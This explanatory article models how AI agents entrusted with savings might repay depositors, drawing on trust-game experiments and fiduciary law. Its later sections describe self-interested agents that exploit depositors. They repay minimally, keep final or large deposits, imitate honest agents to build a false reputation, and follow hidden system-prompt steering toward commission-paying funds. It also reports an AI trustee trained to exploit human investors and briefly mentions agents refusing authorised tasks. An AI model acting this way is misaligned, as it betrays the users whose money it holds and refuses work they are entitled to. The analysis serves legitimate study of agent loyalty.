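# What objective an AI should hold when people trust it with money or other resources

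## Trust, repayment and three possible objectives

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps, such as placing trades or moving funds, without a person approving each one. When an agent handles somebody else's money, the amount it returns depends on its objective, which is the quantity its makers trained or instructed it to maximize or minimize. Economists have studied the same situation between people since the 1990s with an experiment called the trust game, and their work supplies most of the terms and numbers for comparing objectives.

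Suppose a woman has $200 to spare at the end of every month. She sends part of it to an AI agent that a finance company runs. The agent trades with the money for a few weeks and then pays some amount into her account. She can see what she sent and what arrived. She cannot see what the agent earned in between, so a payment of $120 on a deposit of $100 might be nearly all of the proceeds or a small slice of them. Nor does any agreement fix the size of the payment, which leaves her with no claim if it is small. What she does control is the next deposit. If the payments disappoint her she can send less, or stop. (Most real accounts come with written terms and a regulator, which narrow the agent's freedom but rarely remove it.)

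### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, reduced this kind of situation to two decisions. Two strangers each start with $10. One, the investor, decides how much of their $10 to pass to the other, the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. They play only once, and neither learns who the other is. The design deliberately removes the usual reasons for repaying: a reputation to protect, a contract or a threat of punishment.

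The factor of three is the multiplier. Both players know it, so the investor knows exactly how much the trustee received. The woman with the $200 lacks the equivalent information, and neither she nor the investor can enforce repayment.

For relationships that last, researchers use a version with ten rounds. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017), in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction*, describe its standard form. The same two people play throughout. In each round the investor receives 20 new units and sends some part of them, *s*, which the experimenter turns into 3*s*. The trustee, who has no starting money in this version, sends back an amount *r*, anywhere from nothing to the whole 3*s*. Nobody multiplies the repayment. At the end of the round the two players have:

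investor: 20 − *s* + *r*

trustee: 3*s* − *r*

Take a round in which the investor sends 10, so that the trustee holds 30, and compare three repayments.

| Repayment | Repaid share of the 30 | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | one third | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | one half | 25 | 15 |

Each row adds up to 40. When the two formulas are added, *r* cancels and the total is 20 + 2*s*. Within a round, the investor alone determines how much money there is, from 20 units if they send nothing to 60 if they send everything, and the trustee only decides how to divide it.

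The investor breaks even with a repayment of 10. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), when the investment is tripled, the investor gains only if more than a third of the tripled sum comes back. If the investment were doubled, the threshold would be half.

In this example a repayment of 10 also leaves the players with equal earnings, but that is a coincidence of the numbers. Setting the two formulas equal gives *r* = 2*s* − 10, so an investor who sends all 20 needs 30 back for equality, and one who sends 5 needs nothing. Splitting the tripled sum evenly equalises earnings only when the investor has sent everything. The repayment needed for equality also depends on the trustee's starting money. *Aging and wisdom* sets out the payoffs of the original game, in which the trustee also begins with $10, and notes that many replications drop that endowment. With the endowment,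 equal earnings require the trustee to return two thirds of the tripled sum. An instruction to "split it evenly" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether "it" means the tripled sum or the players' total earnings.

### Why a selfish trustee repays nothing

In a single round, the trustee decides how much to repay after receiving the money, and there is no later round in which the investor could reward repayment. The trustee's payoff, 3*s* − *r*, falls by one unit for every unit repaid, so a trustee who cares only about that payoff keeps everything. An investor who foresees this expects to end with 20 − *s*, and so sends nothing. The investor finishes with 20 and the trustee with 0, when they could have had 60 between them. Game theorists call this pair of plans the subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing their own plan at any stage of the game.

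Playing ten rounds does not change the prediction if both players know that the tenth is the last. The tenth round is a single game, so a selfish trustee keeps everything and the investor sends nothing. Nothing done in round nine can change that, so repaying the investor then won't earn the trustee another deposit. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Hula and colleagues call the resulting exchange trivial, and add that real players behave quite differently. The argument is valid, but it assumes that each player is selfish, is certain that the other is selfish, and reasons all the way back from the last round to the first.

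### What people do

EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a university account of the 1995 experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 investors sent something and five sent the full $10. The average amount sent was $5.16. Of the 28 trustees whose investor sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than the investor had sent. Investors lost about 50 cents on average, but those who sent $5 got back an average of $7.17, and those who sent all $10 got back an average of $10.20.

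The experimenters then gave a new group of players a report of what the first 32 pairs had done. Although the report showed that many trustees kept the money, the new investors sent slightly more on average, $5.36, and this time came out $1.10 ahead. The statistical support for a rise in repayments was weak, however. Sending money also doesn't seem to be a simple failure to think ahead. FORRT's *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2000 re-examination by Ortmann and colleagues, who found the results fairly robust even when they prompted players to reason strategically.

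The experiment had only 32 pairs of Minnesota undergraduates, which is weak evidence for a general claim, but it has been repeated many times. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, investors sent 50% of their endowment, and in the 137 games with usable data on repayment, trustees returned 37% of what they had available. With the ten-round payoffs, an investor who sends 10 at those averages gets back about 11 and ends the round with 21, compared with 20 for keeping everything. Trusting was therefore slightly profitable on average, though results varied a good deal.

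In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier working paper on 84 replications, Johnson and Mislin traced about 40% of the variation in sending and 30% of the variation in repayment to how researchers ran the game. Average sending ranged from 31% of the endowment in one study to 76% in another. Some researchers doubled the money instead of tripling it, and in the 2011 analysis the size of the multiplier significantly affected how much trustees returned. A designer who wants a human benchmark for an AI trustee should probably treat 37% as the middle of a wide range.

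Student samples are less of a problem than they might seem. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) ran the game with 7,236 people in samples representative of the adult populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, investors sent 60% and trustees returned 34% of what they had. That 34% is not strictly comparable with a share of the tripled sum, because it counts the trustee's own 10-unit endowment as money available to return. When the investor had sent half, repayments clustered at the amount that repaid what the investor had sent and the amount that left both players with equal earnings. Many trustees apparently aim for one of these outcomes, and few return the average share.

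According to *The Trust-Building Game* (2025), Cochard and colleagues found in 2004 that both sending and repayment rise over the rounds of a repeated game, but that trust often drops suddenly near the end. This drop looks like a weaker form of the backward reasoning above, limited to the last few rounds.

An investor can punish a poor repayment only by sending less in later rounds, and the data that Hula and colleagues analyse show this happening. The data cover 93 healthy investors, 38 of them paired with healthy trustees and 55 with trustees who had borderline personality disorder, a condition that makes relationships hard to sustain. Investments averaged about half the endowment, but in the second half of the game investors paired with patients sent considerably less. In one of those pairs the trustee made a poor repayment in round three, and the investor sent nothing in round four. The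 same thing happened in rounds six and seven. After a generous repayment in round eight the investor invested again, but only at a low level, and in round ten the trustee kept everything. The woman with the $200 has about as much power to enforce repayment as this investor had.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In this literature, trust describes the investor's behavior and trustworthiness describes the trustee's. Johnson and Mislin measure trust as the share of the endowment sent, which is *s*/20 in the ten-round game, and trustworthiness as the share of the multiplied sum returned, *r*/3*s*. An AI agent's objective directly affects its trustworthiness, but it affects people's trust only through the repayments they see or what they hear or assume about the agent. People may therefore send a lot to an agent that will keep it, or refuse to deal with one that would have repaid well.

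Neither measure isolates a single motive. An investor may send money because they expect it back or because they are happy for the other player to have it. One way to separate these motives is for the experimenter to triple the money people send but give the recipient no chance to return any. *The effects of exposure to images of others' suffering and vulnerability* cites an experiment in which Cox did this. People sent about 36% of their money when nothing could come back, against 60% in the ordinary game. On those numbers, more than half of what looks like trust is generosity. Kovacs and colleagues similarly found that, in their samples, how much a person gave away in a separate task with no repayment predicted how much they sent better than their expected return did. Only about 44% of investors' choices looked explainable strictly by self-interest. It would be rash to assume that people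 feel the same generosity towards a company's software.

Giving in the separate task also predicted repayment better than any other factor Kovacs and colleagues measured, including a player's general tendency to reciprocate cooperation, but it explained only about a tenth of the variation in repayment. Human trustworthiness comes from a mixture of motives that nobody has fully separated. With an AI trustee, someone can at least try to choose the motive and write it down.

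### Three objectives, written out

Here the AI is the trustee, and its "side" is whoever keeps what it earns, usually the deployer, meaning the company or person who runs it. *X* is the total its side earns over the whole relationship, which is the sum of 3*s* − *r* across all rounds. *Y* is the total the investor has at the end, which is the sum of 20 − *s* + *r* across all rounds. If the future is uncertain, *X* and *Y* are expected totals.

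**The self-interested objective** is to maximise *X*.

Without the words "over the whole relationship", the objective collapses into the single-round case, where the best repayment is always zero. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) describes an experiment where this ambiguity arose with language models playing the investor. Each model had $10 a round for ten rounds and faced a simple program that returned a fixed share of the tripled money. When the program returned half, a model could finish with $150 by sending everything. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, told to maximise profit, finished with about two thirds of that, which is what a player gets by sending nothing. o1-mini's reasoning treated the exchange as a one-shot game. DeepSeek-R1, given the same instruction, reached 90% of the maximum, and its reasoning considered sending a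 small amount first to see what came back. These models are old now, and newer ones may well do better. But the instruction was ambiguous, and a designer who writes "maximise profit" without a time horizon leaves the model to infer the most important part of the objective.

**The inequity-averse objective** is to maximise one's own earnings less a penalty for any gap. The usual formula comes from two economists: Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed it in 1999 to explain why people act fairly in some experiments and ruthlessly in others. For two players, from the trustee's point of view, it is:

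*U* = *X* − α · max(*Y* − *X*, 0) − β · max(*X* − *Y*, 0)

*U* is the score the trustee tries to maximize. max(*Y* − *X*, 0) is how far the trustee is behind, or zero if it is not behind, and α (alpha) is the weight on each unit of that shortfall. max(*X* − *Y*, 0) is how far the trustee is ahead, and β (beta) is the weight on each unit of that lead. At most one penalty applies at a time. If both weights are zero, the formula reduces to the self-interested objective.

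When the investor sends 10, a trustee who keeps all 30 is ahead by 20 and scores 30 − 20β. One who repays 10 has no gap and scores 20. One who repays 15 is behind by 10 and scores 15 − 10α. The first two scores are equal when β is 0.5, which matches Fehr and Schmidt's interpretation. At 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, because the transfer costs one dollar and closes the gap by two. At β = 1, the player would be willing to burn a dollar just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. The weight α applies when a player is behind. That player will pay a dollar to destroy some of the other's money if the damage is large enough, and with α = 4, damage of $1.25 is enough.

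Fehr and Schmidt require the weight β to be at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α, based on evidence that people mind being behind more than being ahead. These are claims about people, but a designer can give an AI any weights, including a large β with α set to zero, and so has to choose them on other grounds.

In *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) keep only the penalty for being ahead. They call its weight "guilt" and write it as α, whereas Fehr and Schmidt write it as β. They adopted the penalty partly because many trustees return an even split in the tenth round, when no further deposit can follow. In their model, a player with guilt below about 0.3 behaves much like one with no guilt, and a player with guilt above 0.5 behaves much like one with the full weight of 1.

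They also apply the penalty to each round separately, whereas the formula above applies it to running totals. A trustee who finishes one round 10 ahead and the next round 10 behind has no gap over the two rounds together, but is penalized twice when each round is counted separately. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), which trains AI agents with the Fehr–Schmidt terms, compares discounted running sums of past rewards, on the reasonable ground that a single reward is weak evidence of who is ahead.

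Two further features of the function matter outside the laboratory. First, with more than two players, each player compares its own earnings with everyone else's and averages the penalties, so gaps among the others don't affect its penalty. An agent with a thousand depositors could treat one far better than another without extra penalty, as long as its own position relative to each stayed the same on average. Second, the function takes equal earnings as the fair outcome. Fehr and Schmidt defend this for experiments, where subjects arrive as equals and get their roles by chance, unlike a saver and a finance company. They leave the right point of comparison in other settings as an empirical question.

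A stricter version of this objective, the **gap-minimising objective**, is to make |*X* − *Y*|, the absolute difference between the two totals, as small as possible. It gives no weight to how much anybody earns. If the investor sends 5 and gets nothing back, both players end with 15. If the investor sends 20 and gets back 30, both end with 30. The gap-minimising objective ranks these rounds as equally good, but the Fehr–Schmidt function ranks the second higher because it also counts the trustee's own earnings. People who ask for an AI that "keeps things equal" could mean either objective.

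**The welfare-maximising objective** is to maximise the total earnings of everyone counted. If that means the investor and the AI's side, the total is *X* + *Y*. Mohamed and colleagues train agents on a similar objective, in which each agent adds a weighted average of the others' outcomes to its own reward. Adding up earnings treats a dollar as worth the same to whoever receives it. This simplification is convenient but inaccurate when, for example, one party is a pensioner and the other is a bank. The objective is also undefined until its author specifies whose earnings count. In the round where the investor sends 10, repayments of 0, 10 and 15 all score 40 if the total includes both sides. If it includes only the investor, they score 10, 20 and 25.

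## Whose gain the AI should count

Like the welfare-maximising objective, the self-interested objective does not specify whose gain counts, though the omission is easier to miss here. A person who maximises their own earnings gets to spend them, but a program's earnings go to somebody else. Until the designer specifies who that is, "maximise *X*" does not settle how much the program should repay.

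### One savings agent, three beneficiaries

Suppose the woman with $200 a month can make two deposits of $100, and the agent's trading triples each to $300. That is the multiplier from the experiments, and it is far better than any real account offers. She makes the second deposit only if the first brings back at least $120. The agent has all this information, and its objective is to maximise what its own side earns over both deposits.

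First, the agent could act for her. Its score would then count her gain, so every dollar it held back would lower its score, and it would repay $300 both times. The firm that runs it could still earn money by charging her a flat fee of, say, $10 a month. The fee wouldn't change with the repayment, so it would give the agent no reason to repay less.

If the agent instead acts for the finance company, which keeps whatever the agent does not repay, it is in the trustee's position in the trust game. Repaying nothing on the first deposit earns the company $300 and ends the relationship. Repaying $120 leaves the company $180 and brings in a second deposit, on which the agent repays nothing, for a total of $480. In this second case, the woman deposits $200 and gets back $120.

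In the third arrangement, a platform stands between her and the funds that do the trading. The platform keeps none of the proceeds but collects a commission from whichever fund its agent picks. Suppose one fund would return $250 to her and pay the platform $5, while another would return $150 and pay the platform $20. An agent acting for the platform picks the second fund. It has no reason to withhold her money at the end, since the platform wouldn't receive it, but it also has no reason to find her the better fund.

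| The agent acts for | It maximises | First repayment | Last repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saver | What she ends with | $300 | $300 |
| The finance company | What the company keeps | $120 | $0 |
| The platform | Commission | $150 | $150 |

The other objectives have the same problem, because measuring a gap requires naming two parties. In the platform's second fund, the woman gains $50 on each deposit, the platform gains $20 and the fund keeps $130. An agent would give her less if it closed the gap between her and the platform, and more if it closed the gap between her and the fund.

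These figures are invented, but commissions of this kind exist. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites Daydream, an AI shopping service that takes a 20% commission. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, discusses Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, which buys goods from competing websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives, or whether advertising deals affect the recommendations. Since Amazon is also a seller, it is hard to say which row of the table this agent belongs in.

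A deployer can also move an agent from one row to another without retraining it. Companies steer a language model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and the user normally doesn't see. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that these secret instructions may conflict with the user's own. Adding one sentence about preferred funds would be enough to move the woman's agent to the third row. She would see $150 come back on her $100 deposit and would probably be pleased.

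### How people treat a machine that earns for someone

*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 studies in which people played against computers. It found that 132 of the studies told participants nothing about where the machine's earnings went, and only nine paid the earnings to a person.

To test whether it matters, they recruited 1,198 Americans online, of whom 899 made decisions. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of them better for the decision-maker, and was paid for one of those choices, picked at random. The partner was passive in some games, but in others moved first and could treat the decision-maker kindly or unkindly by handing over the choice. The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups, which differed in who the partner was and who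 received the partner's money.

| Partner | Who received the partner's money | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants were told nothing | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Participants were somewhat less generous when a person received the money through a machine, and far less generous when the person was removed. The researchers also estimated β, the weight that Fehr and Schmidt's formula puts on being ahead. It was 0.35 towards a human partner, about 0.25 towards a machine with a human beneficiary, and roughly zero in the other three groups. At those values, a participant who was ahead would give up 53 pence to give a human partner a pound, and about 31 pence if the pound reached a person through a machine.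 Participants who knew of no human beneficiary also showed no tendency to return a kindness.

People who were not told who received the machine's earnings behaved as if the machine kept the money. Afterwards, 41.9% of them wrote that nobody received it. That belief seems to have been convenient, because when the researchers showed the same instructions to 150 new people, who had no decisions to make and so nothing to justify, only 18.2% believed this.

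How far this applies to a savings agent is uncertain. The "programmer" was one of the experimenters, who put the money into the research budget, and people may feel differently about a bank's shareholders. The participants were also deciding what to give a machine, which makes them more like someone who owes an AI money than like a depositor. Still, the gap between 24% and 14% is large enough that experiments on cooperation with AI are hard to interpret unless they specify a beneficiary.

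In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024), 1,847 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. People cooperated most with other people, less with an algorithm that imitated human play, and least with one that maximised its own profit. The experimenters kept the algorithms' earnings but didn't tell participants what happened to them. Participants may therefore have cooperated less with algorithms partly because they believed no person would lose out if they defected. That belief can't easily explain why they cooperated least with the profit-maximising algorithm, since they knew equally little about the earnings of both algorithms.

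### The duty to put another's interest first

Lawyers have an old answer to the question of whose gain an agent should count. A fiduciary is someone whom the law binds to put another person's interest first in the matters entrusted to them, as a lawyer must for a client. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a description of this duty of loyalty as a shift "from self-serving to other-serving". A savings agent under such a duty would have to be in the first row of the table. (The vocabulary is unfortunate here: in law a trustee is a fiduciary, while the trustee in a trust game owes the investor nothing.)

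The duty is stricter than a ban on causing harm. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because her own interest entered into the decision. By the same reasoning, the platform's agent would be at fault for choosing a fund by its commission, even if that fund happened to earn the woman the most that month. A fiduciary may still run a profitable business, but it must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, otherwise keep the conflict from influencing its judgment, and give up the activity if it can do neither.

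A human adviser can try to ignore a commission when forming a view. Lange doubts that this works as well for commercial assistants, whose training optimises the same measure of user engagement that earns the company money. A savings agent built to maximise the company's earnings seems an even harder case, because it has no separate judgment to protect from the conflict of interest. The company would have to change the agent's objective.

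The law currently imposes little of this on AI. Erickson (2026) notes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational AI owes its users no fiduciary duty. Human investment advisers often do, but the law firm ZwillGen describes one who nominally supervises 10,000 AI-managed accounts and can't exercise real judgment over any single decision. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect judges to impose such a duty on AI through existing agency law, which governs people who act for others. Agency law treats software as an instrument and requires the principal to control the agent, but a customer doesn't control the company that provides the software. They therefore want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on companies that develop and deploy AI agents, starting with finance and healthcare. Those companies would have to disclose commissions, refrain from steering users towards their own products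 at the users' expense, and get consent before using people's data for other purposes or taking certain high-stakes actions.

Mark Warner, a US senator, introduced a bill along these lines, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes it as pending before the Senate commerce committee. It covers agents that users authorise to act for them on large online platforms. The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), lets providers charge users a fee and prevents any contract or consent form from waiving the agent's duties. Davis Wright Tremaine expects such duties to push companies from advertising towards subscriptions and flat fees, which is how the firm in the first row of the table gets paid.

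The draft's wording has the same ambiguity as the word "self-interested". It forbids managing a user's accounts in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", and it defines that agent as software. Since software keeps nothing, the provider would be the one to gain, but the clause, read literally, doesn't cover the provider. Other clauses, against foreseeable harm and against defying the user's reasonable expectations, would probably cover most of the same conduct, but naming the provider would be simpler.

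### Objections to the duty

Some agents openly work for the seller. Like a shop assistant, who isn't expected to recommend the cheaper shop next door, such an agent already owes loyalty to the company it sells for. Requiring it to put the buyer first as well would give it two principals with opposed interests. The main proposals largely accept this. Genasci Smith and colleagues apply their duty only when an agent acts on a user's behalf with authority the user has delegated, and only within the limits of that authority. *Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, observes that consumer law has traditionally expected the same conduct from sellers and from those who help consumers choose, and suggests a higher standard for some of those who help.

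On that view, the finance company in the second row may owe the woman no loyalty, as long as it doesn't pose as her representative. The dispute is then over what counts as posing. Lange argues that the duty arises when a company undertakes, even by implication, to act for someone who reasonably relies on it, and that a product's design can amount to such an undertaking whatever the contract says. Under this test, an app that introduces itself as "your savings assistant" and asks about her retirement plans would probably owe her that duty. The test seems right, because the woman decides how much to deposit based on what the app leads her to believe, and she probably hasn't studied the contract.

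Another objection is that companies also answer to shareholders. Lange cites Khan and Pozen, two legal scholars who in 2019 attacked a broader plan to make digital platforms fiduciaries for their users' data. They argued that the conflict was built into the business, that nobody could enforce the duty at such a scale, and that the fiduciary label might crowd out stronger regulation. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that doctors and financial firms already manage duties to clients alongside duties to shareholders. This answers the objection about conflict better than the one about enforcement. They concede that a user can't see an agent favouring an affiliate and that each loss is usually too small to sue over, so they don't rely on private lawsuits alone. The woman who can't see what her agent earned is in this position.

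Testing agents before release might help. *Loyal Agent Evals*, from Loyal Agents, a project of Consumer Reports and Stanford University, pairs a contractual promise of loyalty with a test of 47 scenarios. One failure it records is an agent refusing tasks the user had authorised, so a loyal agent can also fail by being too cautious. The project warns against treating the pass rates as evidence about anything beyond those scenarios.

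### When money paid to an AI does not come back

Even when a seller's agent is honest, there is a question of where its earnings go next. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, November 2026) includes a small model in which a person does better by not buying from a more capable AI. Two humans and an AI share a single unit of money. Whoever holds it can buy a service, and the benefit depends on the seller.

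| Buyer | From the AI | From the first human | From the second human |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human | 100 | – | 5 |
| Second human | 80 | 100 | – |
| AI | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |

The AI gains most by serving itself, so it never spends the unit on a human. If the first human buys from the AI, she gets a benefit of 100 once and never gets the unit back. If she buys from the second human, she gets only 5, but he then spends the unit on her, so she has it back two steps later. Let γ (gamma) be the discount factor, the fraction of a benefit's value that remains after each step of waiting. Her total from repeating this trade is 5 + 5γ² + 5γ⁴ + … = 5/(1 − γ²). When γ is close enough to 1, this total exceeds 100, and the two humans trade only with each other.

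The sum exceeds 100 only when γ is above about 0.975, which is a demanding condition. If γ is read as a continuation probability, the relationship must be expected to last about 40 steps. The example also depends on the second human's rewards. Yang and colleagues describe the AI as offering the humans a better immediate reward, but the second human gets 100 from his neighbour and only 80 from the AI, so he gives up nothing by staying away from the AI. If he got only 5 from his neighbour, he would need the same extreme patience, and she would have to rely on him to have it.

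*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reaches a broader conclusion. In its model of two powerful agents and two weaker ones, the two groups never trade with each other in equilibrium if every powerful seller offers any buyer more than every weaker seller does. The agents care only about their long-run average benefit, which amounts to unlimited patience. They spend fixed fractions of their money, and the total amount of money never grows. The paper leaves discounting and a growing money supply to later work. A savings agent that turns $100 into $300 falls outside both models.

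Both models also assume that the AI spends its earnings as if they were its own. If an owner instead receives the unit and spends it on the first human's services, it returns to her after two steps, just as it would if she bought from her neighbour, but she collects 100 each time instead of 5. Buying from the AI is then better for her however patient she is. Real AI companies pay staff, suppliers, taxes and shareholders, so some of the money goes back into circulation, though not necessarily to the people who lost customers to the AI.

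## What a self-interested AI does with entrusted money

The only reason for an agent that works for the finance company to repay the woman with the $200 is to get her next deposit. The strength of that reason depends on how fast her money grows and how likely she is to come back.

### When repaying is profitable

Let *m* be the multiplier and *d* the probability that the game continues after each round. In every round the investor sends the same amount *s*, and the trustee repays a share *q* of the multiplied sum *ms*. If the trustee ever repays less, the investor stops sending money for good.

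A trustee who sticks to this arrangement keeps (1 − *q*)*ms* per round. The expected number of rounds is 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*), so the trustee's expected total is (1 − *q*)*ms*/(1 − *d*). A trustee who betrays the investor keeps *ms* once and gets nothing afterwards. Sticking to the arrangement earns at least as much when 1 − *q* ≥ 1 − *d*, or more simply when *q* ≤ *d*. The investor gets back *qms* for a deposit of *s*, and so avoids a loss only if *q* is at least 1/*m*. Together:

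1/*m* ≤ *q* ≤ *d*

A share that suits both players exists only if *d* is at least 1/*m*. This is easy to satisfy when money triples, because *d* need only be one third, which means a relationship that lasts a round and a half on average. If money grew by less, *d* would have to be higher.

| Multiplier | Lowest share the investor accepts | Lowest *d* that supports it | Average length of the relationship |
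|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.33 | 1.5 rounds |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 1.1 | 91% | 0.91 | 11 rounds |
| 1.01 | 99% | 0.99 | 101 rounds |

An agent that earned 1% a month would be doing very well by ordinary standards, but it would have to hand back 99% of what it held. A selfish agent would do that only if it expected the relationship to last more than eight years. Laboratory games therefore understate how much money an agent gives up by being honest with real savings, where courts and regulators have to supply much of the missing incentive.

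Even when the condition holds, the trustee gains by repaying as little as the investor will tolerate. For example, suppose the multiplier is 3, the continuation probability is 0.9 and the investor sends all 20 units each round.

| Repaid share | Trustee's expected total | Investor's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 400 | 200 |
| One half | 300 | 300 |
| Nine tenths | 60 | 540 |

A selfish trustee would honour any of these shares, but it prefers the first, which leaves the investor with what they would have had by sending nothing. In practice it would pay slightly more, to give them a reason to invest. The share they settle on depends on the investor's alternatives as well as the algebra. If the investor refuses anything below one half, the selfish trustee repays half. If a competitor offers 60%, that becomes the new minimum. The woman with the $200, however, can't see what share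 she is getting.

The calculation also assumes an unforgiving investor. If *d* is 0.5 and the investor leaves only half the time after a betrayal, the highest share a selfish trustee will honour drops from one half to one third. If the investor is even more forgiving and the money is tripled, no share the trustee would honour returns the investor's full stake, and the trustee keeps everything.

A self-interested agent also has reason to keep an unusually large deposit. Suppose the woman normally deposits $100, the agent triples it and repays a third, and *d* is 0.9. Each repayment costs the agent $100 and protects future profits worth $1,800 on average. Then she sells her car and deposits $2,000. Repaying a third would now cost the agent $2,000, which is more than the $1,800 it would protect, so the agent keeps the whole $6,000 and loses her as a customer. She could not have predicted this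 from years of good repayments on small deposits.

### The last round

In a round that both players know to be the last, *d* is zero, so a selfish trustee will repay nothing. If both reason backwards from there, the player with the money will never entrust any of it. An uncertain ending avoids this problem because another round might always follow.

With an AI agent, the two sides may have different beliefs about which round is the last. A company that plans to close its savings product in June knows that the May deposits are the final ones, while the depositors expect to continue. An agent could also predict from a customer's spending that she is about to move her savings elsewhere. It would then put the probability of another deposit near zero and treat her current one as the last, even though the month seems ordinary to her.

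Reputation can postpone the betrayal even when everybody knows the final date. Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed how in 1982. In their models, a chain store fights a ruinous price war against one newcomer to frighten off the next. This works because the newcomers see a small chance that the store simply enjoys fighting. In a trust game, the equivalent is a small chance that the trustee is honest.

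In a version with ten rounds, the investor sends either all 20 units or nothing in each round, and the trustee repays either half of the 60 or nothing. The investor gains 10 if the trustee repays and loses 20 if it doesn't, so sending makes sense when the chance of repayment is at least two thirds. A few trustees are honest and always repay half, while the rest are selfish.

In round ten every selfish trustee keeps the money, so the investor sends only if they are at least two thirds sure that the trustee is honest. In round nine, a selfish trustee can gain by passing as honest. It can repay just often enough that a repayment raises the investor's confidence to two thirds. Since some selfish trustees now repay too, the investor needs to be only (2/3)², or 44%, sure to send in round nine. Each earlier round multiplies the required confidence by another two thirds, so in round one the investor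 will send if they are at least (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, sure that the trustee is honest.

If one in ten trustees is honest, a selfish trustee in this example always repays in the first four rounds, starts to cheat occasionally in the fifth and always keeps the money in the tenth. The investor learns nothing in the first four rounds about which kind of trustee they have, because both kinds always repay. Selfish savings agents could similarly imitate a few loyal ones in a market, so a short record of good repayments would be poor evidence of which kind a depositor had.

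Fudenberg and Levine extended the theory in 1989 to a patient player who meets a long series of short-lived opponents. If the opponents think there is even a small chance that the player is committed to some policy, the player can earn nearly as much as if they were certain of it. For a selfish trustee, the most valuable policy to be known for is returning the lowest share that investors will accept, so reputation doesn't make it generous. The argument is also weaker in a trust game than in a price war, because an investor who sends nothing sees no repayment, so a trustee that nobody trusts can't build a record.

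### A trustee trained against human investors

These models all assume that investors calculate how much to invest. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead trained an AI trustee to make money from how people actually invest.

The researchers first needed a stand-in for human investors, because an agent that learns by trial and error needs far more games than people can play. They recruited 232 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play the ten-round game as investors against a trustee that chose its repayments at random. People generally sent more after a larger repayment. The researchers then trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier rounds, to predict each investor's next move. The *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* reports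 that the network was very small, with only three recurrent units.

Next the researchers froze this network and trained the trustee against it. The trustee used deep Q-learning, a method in which a second network estimates how much each action will eventually earn. In each round it received the investor model's internal memory, the model's predictions, the amount just sent and the round number. It could repay 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. Its reward was the total it kept over ten rounds, and the researchers did not program it to build trust. They tried a range of training settings and kept the version that did best in 15,000 simulated games.

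Finally, 209 new people played against the trained trustee for a cent per unit they earned. During each game, the investor model processed the person's moves and passed its updated memory to the trustee, but it made no choices.

In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a self-interested AI trustee repaid investors generously at the start, then cut its repayments sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round. When an investor began by sending very little, it sent back as much as 75% of the tripled sum to encourage larger investments. It earned 273 units from the human investors. Its earnings were significantly higher than those of a trustee that repaid at random and of another that the researchers had trained to equalise earnings.

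The trustee's 273 units fell well short of the maximum. An investor who sent everything and was content to break even would have given it 420: 40 in each of nine rounds and 60 in the last. The trustee did a little worse against real people than in simulation, which Dezfouli and colleagues attribute partly to differences between the two groups of participants.

The repayments differ from the steady minimum in the algebra above, probably because people forgive. If investors had left for good after one poor repayment, the sharp cuts would have been expensive for the trustee. Real investors reduced their deposits gradually, so the trustee could exploit early goodwill over several rounds. The limited choice of repayments may also have contributed, because the trustee could not return the break-even share of one third and had to choose between 25%, at which the investor loses money, and 50%.

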